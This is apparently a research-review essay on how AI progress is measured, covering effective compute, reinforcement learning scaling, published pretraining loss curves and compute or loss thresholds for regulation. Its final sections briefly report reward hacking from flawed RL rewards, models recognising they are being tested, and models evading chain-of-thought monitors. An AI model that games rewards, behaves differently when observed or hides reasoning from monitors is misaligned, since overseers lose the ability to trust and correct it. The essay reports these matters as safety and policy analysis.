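Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company that already uses the design raises its training compute from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, its compute grows 100,000-fold, but its effective compute, measured against the ordinary design, grows about 364,000-fold. The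 extra factor of 3.6 looks like algorithmic progress, although nobody has invented anything since the first run.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small when a company compares methods only a few months or a year apart. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. Both figures are correct, but only the second removes the effect of the larger run.

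Algorithmic gains that depend on scale partly support using raw compute as an indicator. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, some of the progress that earlier studies credited to algorithms would not have happened without larger training runs. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates that methods improve only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed.

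### An input measured by its output

Effective compute explains why models improved faster than their training compute grew, but it is much less useful as an independent measure of progress, because researchers infer efficiency from performance. The formula in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" makes this plain. If b₀ is the quality of algorithms in the base year, a model's effective compute is

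F × e^((b − b₀) / k) = e^((C − b₀) / k)

Training compute, F, no longer appears on the right-hand side. Two models with the same capability score have the same effective compute, even if one took a hundred times as many operations to train. Effective compute calculated this way for each model is the benchmark score in different units, with all the faults of the underlying benchmarks.

Forecasters can avoid the circularity by applying one average rate of algorithmic progress to every model. Effective compute then depends only on a model's operations and its release date, so they can calculate it before anyone tests the model. But this credits every developer with average methods. At a rate of threefold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would get a 1.6-fold advantage over Llama 3.1 405B for being five months newer, though it matched that model with an eleventh of the chip-hours.

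Uncertainty in an average rate also carries over into any forecast that uses it. If compute is multiplied by 4 each year and efficiency by anything from 1 to 50, effective compute is multiplied by between 64 and 8 million over three years. If algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent progress, as Anthropic said in December 2026, then efficiency is the more important factor as well as the less certain one.

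AI companies could narrow that range by training models with old and new methods, using equal compute, and comparing the results. Davidson has asked them to publish such comparisons. Each comparison would still apply only to the tests and amount of compute the company chose.

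## Reinforcement learning and inference compute (2024–2026)

In 2024, researchers found a way to improve language models that took little extra training compute but changed which kinds of compute mattered. Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A model's pretraining compute therefore nearly equaled its total training compute.

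On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question, neither of which is included in measures of pretraining compute.

The clearest results came from AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 questions on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. All three o1 scores come from the same model, so training compute can't explain the differences between them. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 further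 trained on programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points when allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

Reasoning helped much more on some tests than on others. o1 beat GPT-4o by 77% to 51% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, but only by 91% to 88% on MMLU. On some language tasks, human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit of reasoning as the increase in pretraining compute that would have improved scores by the same amount. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that increase was four times as large on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond.

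### How a model learns to reason

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure, which they used on a model with 8 billion parameters:

1. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per solution.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
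3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average reward from every solution's reward. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The training process adjusts the parameters to make the solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model writes solutions to the next set of problems.

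If all 16 solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute used on that problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write out reasoning for the model to copy. The model tends to reason at greater length because longer reasoning earns more rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, sampling 16 answers per question, and accuracy and answer length rose together, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). Each token takes about the same amount of compute, so a model that has learned to write ten times as much needs about ten times as much compute for every answer it gives to a user.

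### Trading training for thinking time

Researchers had studied the trade-off between training and inference compute before o1. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cites two estimates in *How well does RL scale*, one by Andy Jones in 2021 and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023. Both imply that a developer would need roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute to match the improvement from 100 times as much training compute.

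Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP to answer a question. By these estimates, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could do as well if it used 10^18 FLOP per answer. After about 10 million answers, which a popular service can reach quickly, the extra compute used for answers would cancel out the reduction in training compute. For only a few very valuable questions, though, the smaller model would use much less compute in total.

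In August 2024, a team led by Charlie Snell showed that a small model with extra thinking time could beat one 14 times as large using the same total compute. This worked only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. OpenAI went further with o1, a model it trained to make good use of the extra time.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Developers also wanted to know what they would get for more reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out, and fitted this formula:

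R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of that gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

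The performance ceiling depends on the method as well as the model. Using more precise numbers in the last layer of the network raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. Some methods that did better in short runs did worse in long ones. Two runs with equal reinforcement learning compute can therefore reach quite different levels of performance.

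The formula predicted results well for a single good method. When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, the results up to 100,000 hours followed it closely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found predictions reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but more erratic in coding and planning. These forecasts extend much less far than OpenAI's for GPT-4, whose pretraining loss it predicted from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Each curve also applies to only one model and set of problems. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

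In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. He compared two charts from the o1 announcement, each covering roughly a 100-fold increase in compute. More thinking time raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need nearly two successive 100-fold increases, or about 10,000 times the compute, to match the gain from one 100-fold increase in thinking time.

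Ord combined this with older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute. If 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the pretraining compute, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, then matching one step between GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The low returns are plausible because reinforcement learning provides so little information. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right.

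Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the 10,000-fold figure rests on very few data points, taken from charts without numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their own recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used. OpenAI had little reason at first to make reinforcement learning more efficient, because it took up so little of the company's training compute.

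Epoch also doubted that long reasoning would stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total price fell by about two thirds.

Epoch is right that the 10,000-fold figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning improved models so quickly because it started from a very low base, and this point does not depend on that figure. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase only doubles total training compute, but the next hundredfold increase would multiply it by about 50.

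### How much compute the new stage uses

Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Its share of the total is harder to establish:

| Model | Later training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Published chip-hours, reinforcement learning only |
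| DeepSeek-R1 | about 22% | Epoch AI's count of operations |
| o3 | about 10% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 100% | Epoch AI's range; xAI's launch slide implied 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1% to 100% | Epoch AI's assumption |

For Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, the compute used after pretraining is uncertain by a factor of 100, but the total is uncertain only by a factor of two, from 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Outsiders can therefore still estimate total training compute about as well as before, though they know very little about post-training compute, the part that was growing fastest.

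Epoch cites an estimate that compute for this later training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch judged that such growth was unlikely to continue for much more than another year.

By Epoch's count, DeepSeek's R1 took only 18% more compute than V3, the model it started from. V3 scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and R1 scored 140, a larger gain than models without reasoning typically made in a year. Part of that gain came from letting R1 write longer answers.

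### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, at about 3 × 10^26. GPT-5 therefore probably used about a fifth as much training compute, yet it scored 150 on the ECI, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, which uses round figures, OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model, cutting the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

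According to Epoch, OpenAI used less compute, rather than applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because it was short of time. Reinforcement learning needs carefully prepared tasks and many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model. OpenAI also faced strong competition, especially in programming. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

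Nesov gives another reason, a shortage of suitable chips to run the finished model. A large model needs a lot of fast memory spread over closely connected chips, and OpenAI did not yet have enough Nvidia systems of this kind to serve one to all its users. The size of its main model therefore depended partly on what OpenAI could serve, as well as on what it could train.

Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be expensive to scale up further and OpenAI was adding chips. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best ones, so the growth in record training runs was no longer a good guide to how much compute the leading models used.

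### Did progress speed up?

The ECI, which combines many benchmarks, is one way to check whether reasoning models changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, almost twice as fast. Only 17 models set a record in that time, and the 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

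April 2024 was five months before the first version of o1 came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for METR's time horizons, which seem to have started growing faster in February or March 2024. Several of the models on the faster trend are not reasoning models.

The way the lines were fitted may explain the early date. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning line rose 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on the day o1-preview appeared. Extended backwards, the two lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A method that forces the lines to connect will therefore place a sudden jump in September too early. This does not explain why there are non-reasoning models on METR's faster trend.

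Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The first three consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

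Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without letting them write out any reasoning. The length of task they could handle took about twice as long to double as METR had found when models could reason in writing. Redwood concluded that most gains since GPT-4 had come from written reasoning, which makes inference compute a large part of recent progress.

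In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The gap may mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, forecasters who attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with research mistook a one-time change for the start of a continuing one.

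Epoch's scores support this only in part. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. But the earlier rate was close to the usual rate for reasoning models, and Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The speed-up could still reflect a large increase in reinforcement learning, but not its first use.

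In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered other explanations. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may just have caught up. It may also have raised training compute by an unusually large amount. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large.

### Which compute to count

Pretraining compute is the easiest to estimate and the most closely connected with loss. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, writes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before about March 2026. Over roughly that period, OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 128 to 159, and someone who tracked only pretraining would have missed most of the reason for the rise. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, also found that open-weight models can improve while their pretraining loss stays the same.

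GPT-5 would rank below GPT-4.5 even if the total counted all training compute, including reinforcement learning. That total depends on whether it includes the compute used to train any larger model that wrote some of the training data. The EU's rules exclude this compute.

Compute per problem matters when comparing scores, since o1's result on AIME ranged from 74% to 93% depending on how many answers it produced for each problem. It is an ambiguous measure of progress, because a better model may reach the same score with less thinking, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath.

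Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning does not change a company's total stock of chips, which is used for every stage. The chips are also used for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Nesov compares the systems of about 100,000 H100 chips that trained the largest models of 2024 with an OpenAI site planned for 2026. With 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips, that site could train a model using about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 14 times as much as the 2024 systems, though it would cost about six times as much to build.

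In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez rejected data centre size as a measure because a company could not use all its chips to train one model. That objection is weaker now because chips generating solutions for reinforcement learning can work largely independently of each other, as can chips answering users' questions. A company's chip total gives some indication of what it can attempt, but it still can't show how good any particular model is, and much of that capacity may go to serving customers.

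### The case that compute has only moved

Defenders of compute can point out that o1 fits Sutton's bitter lesson, which covered search as well as learning. *o1 a technical primer* describes o1 as a way to scale search in which the model learns to explore possible solutions in its written reasoning, without a separate search program. On this view, developers had found another use for compute, which remained as important as ever.

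They can also argue that pretraining never stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models released within eight months to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, did at least as well as that relationship predicted. Developers had turned to other methods because they gave better results for less money. In Epoch's data, GPT-4.5 was also the best non-reasoning model, but DeepSeek-R1, released a month earlier, scored two points higher with at most a fiftieth of the compute.

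OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs in 2026 also supports the defence. gw argues that the company solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research and then used chips it had not yet fully exploited. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, which gw's account would help explain.

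All this is good evidence that companies still need compute to improve their models. It is weaker evidence that total compute is a good indicator of progress, because the total treats operations from different stages of training as equally useful. In Epoch's example, raising spending on later training from $2 million to $6 million helped at least as much as raising spending on pretraining from $200 million to $600 million. That hundredfold advantage per dollar shrinks as later training grows, so the same total can represent different amounts of progress from one year to the next.

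## AI companies publish loss curves and compute figures (November and December 2026)

By late 2026, outsiders had to guess how much compute most leading models had taken to train, and they knew even less about how well those models predicted text. On 22 November, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Anthropic released the losses of its own models and said that most of the Claude models it had launched that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

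### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why the company was sharing these figures even though they would give competitors a clearer view of its progress. He argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large amount of data. He therefore wanted companies to compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for loss, and to use it in shared safety standards.

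OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest released model, reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, compared with about 48% at a loss of 0.732.

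Pachocki also said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But he had no formula relating loss to abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How real is the acceleration?

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate. OpenAI would enter Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 range within about three months of November 2026 if the later rate continued.

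Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that loss had hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period had come from later training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

Part of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz noted a concern that the chart might not correct for this. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 900 over 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new method divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.00. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some improvement in GPT-4o. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI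 changed its method again.

Toby Ord worried that the curve's overall shape was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had said it had little held-out data. The test also consists entirely of code, so a company could lower its loss by adding more code to the training mix, without making the model better at other things.

Even an accurate loss curve is hard to convert into a measure of progress, because nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, GPT-6.2 Astra cut GPT-4's avoidable loss (the part above the floor) by about half, but if the floor is 0.3, Astra cut it by only a quarter. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, using ten times the compute cuts avoidable loss by about 30%. If code followed the same rule, Astra's improvement would take about 70 times the compute with a floor of 0.6,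 and about 6 times with a floor of 0.3.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the chart as evidence that pretraining still worked, but wanted to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI plotted them against dates, so its chart can't show how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

### Anthropic's curve

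Anthropic had kept most of the key evidence out of METR's November assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its losses or explain why they were a poor measure, and Kaplan did both on 4 December.

Anthropic's losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the loss curves, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explained. Even Claude 1 has a far lower loss than OpenAI's newest model, but this doesn't show that it predicts text better.

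Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026, though much less so than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from then to the November model. That doubling depends on counting an unreleased model, whereas METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its fit.

### Equal loss, different ability

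Kaplan's main objection was that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The AECI relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. 机器之心 gives these pairs:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
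| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

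Training compute would have failed in the same cases, so replacing it with loss does not solve the problem that reasoning models created. If o3 began from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, as their losses suggest, Epoch's estimate implies that reinforcement learning added only about 10% to o3's total compute. GPT-4.5 took far more compute to train than GPT-4o and still scored below o3.

Loss can also rank recent models in the wrong order when they are close together. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and an AECI score of 177.4, while an unreleased model from August had a better loss (0.238) but a worse score (175.8). The two measures track each other much more closely over longer periods. Between 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, Claude's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and its score rose by 49 points.

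Disagreement also has causes other than reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each choose between two answers ten times. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 90% in nine cases and 1% in the other. Model B gives it 70% in eight cases and 30% in two. Model A is right nine times and Model B eight, but Model B has the lower average loss, 0.53 against 0.56, because one very confident mistake greatly increases Model A's loss.

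### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who worked together on the 2020 scaling law and later co-founded Anthropic, also disclosed a compute figure. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning.

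At least some of the best models of 2026 therefore used less than a fifth of the training compute Epoch estimated for Grok 4, a July 2025 model, and would appear well below it on a chart of training compute. Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains in ability, which made loss a better guide to a model's ability than its total training compute.

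Anthropic did not give figures for individual models, so "most" could leave out its strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 had used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that earlier versions of Opus were among the models below that level. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models. After the announcement, he suggested they might have needed about 25,000 H100 chips' worth of compute, half of what he had assumed. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that outsiders had overestimated its training compute, but it does not show that a company can build the best model with less than 10^26 FLOP.

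Kaplan expected that a developer that put no limits on its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. But he called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's accounts fit this view. At Denain and Wu's prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at most about $560 million, a small part of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on research and serving customers in the third quarter of 2026.

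Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple formula to estimate how much this research compute matters:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI tools double research labour but compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46%. To double the pace, the company has to double its research compute as well. After allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add, Tadepalli attributed less than half of the company's acceleration to AI, while METR estimated 80%. The exact share depends on assumptions about how well compute and labour can replace each other. But if research compute matters this much, the FLOP figure for a final training run leaves out one of the main causes of progress.

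### What this means for compute thresholds

A law that applies only above 10^26 FLOP could miss some very capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers.

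McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He acknowledged that this is a guess, since Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data.

Anthropic proposed the change only for large developers, so it would burden small companies less than it might seem. But better algorithms would offset a tenfold lower threshold in about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or in one year if it improves tenfold.

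The disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN worried that many proposed agreements depend on governments monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. A developer needs a cluster only a tenth as large to train a model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 in the same time, and more organisations can build one of that size without attracting attention.

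Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That gives inspectors some time, but only until methods improve further. They would also have to know a developer's methods before they could work out which clusters to inspect.

### Limits based on loss

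Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to train models below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The companies were already discussing how to slow development. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit usually accounts for better data and algorithms, which can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, a personal view that Mowshowitz quoted. Pachocki also liked that loss does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, and that companies can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

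Compute is easier to check, however, for the reasons Heim and Koessler gave. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, but regulators would need access to those runs to check the forecast. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, also raised the familiar problem that different companies' losses are not comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought an independent organisation could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all companies.

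Cheating is harder to prevent. Kaplan noted that a company could make its loss look worse by changing the learning rate near the end of pretraining or by using a different training objective, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a broad index of abilities, a company would have to release a worse product or cheat on the tests.

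Compute is harder to disguise than loss. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, gave the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but it would give any text containing Z a probability of zero, so its loss on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might find it much harder to decide whether a company had changed its training objective for legitimate reasons.

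Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining might lead companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considered more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a reward error in just one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. He compared four models given the same later training, using an automated test on which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67.

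This is weak evidence that better pretraining makes models safer. It covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which might have improved its behaviour. OpenAI had found that lower loss also carries a risk, because models can then do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. Kaplan answered that the models used as monitors would improve too, but he had no measurement showing that they would keep up.

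Larsen and colleagues supported a loss limit despite these problems, though they preferred other ways to slow development. They warned that companies would keep inventing better methods while the limit was in force. If efficiency improved threefold during a one-year pause, a company could triple its effective compute when the pause ended, without using more chips. Someone could also steal the unused methods. The group also wanted to restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They thought existing pretrained models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

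Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and also testing finished models, including for general ability and the ability to evade monitoring. Companies would also track how much AI was speeding up their research and how much of that work people still did. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test models before release. The proposal would cover reinforcement learning, which a loss limit misses, but limits would again depend on benchmarks that saturate and that models can learn to recognise.
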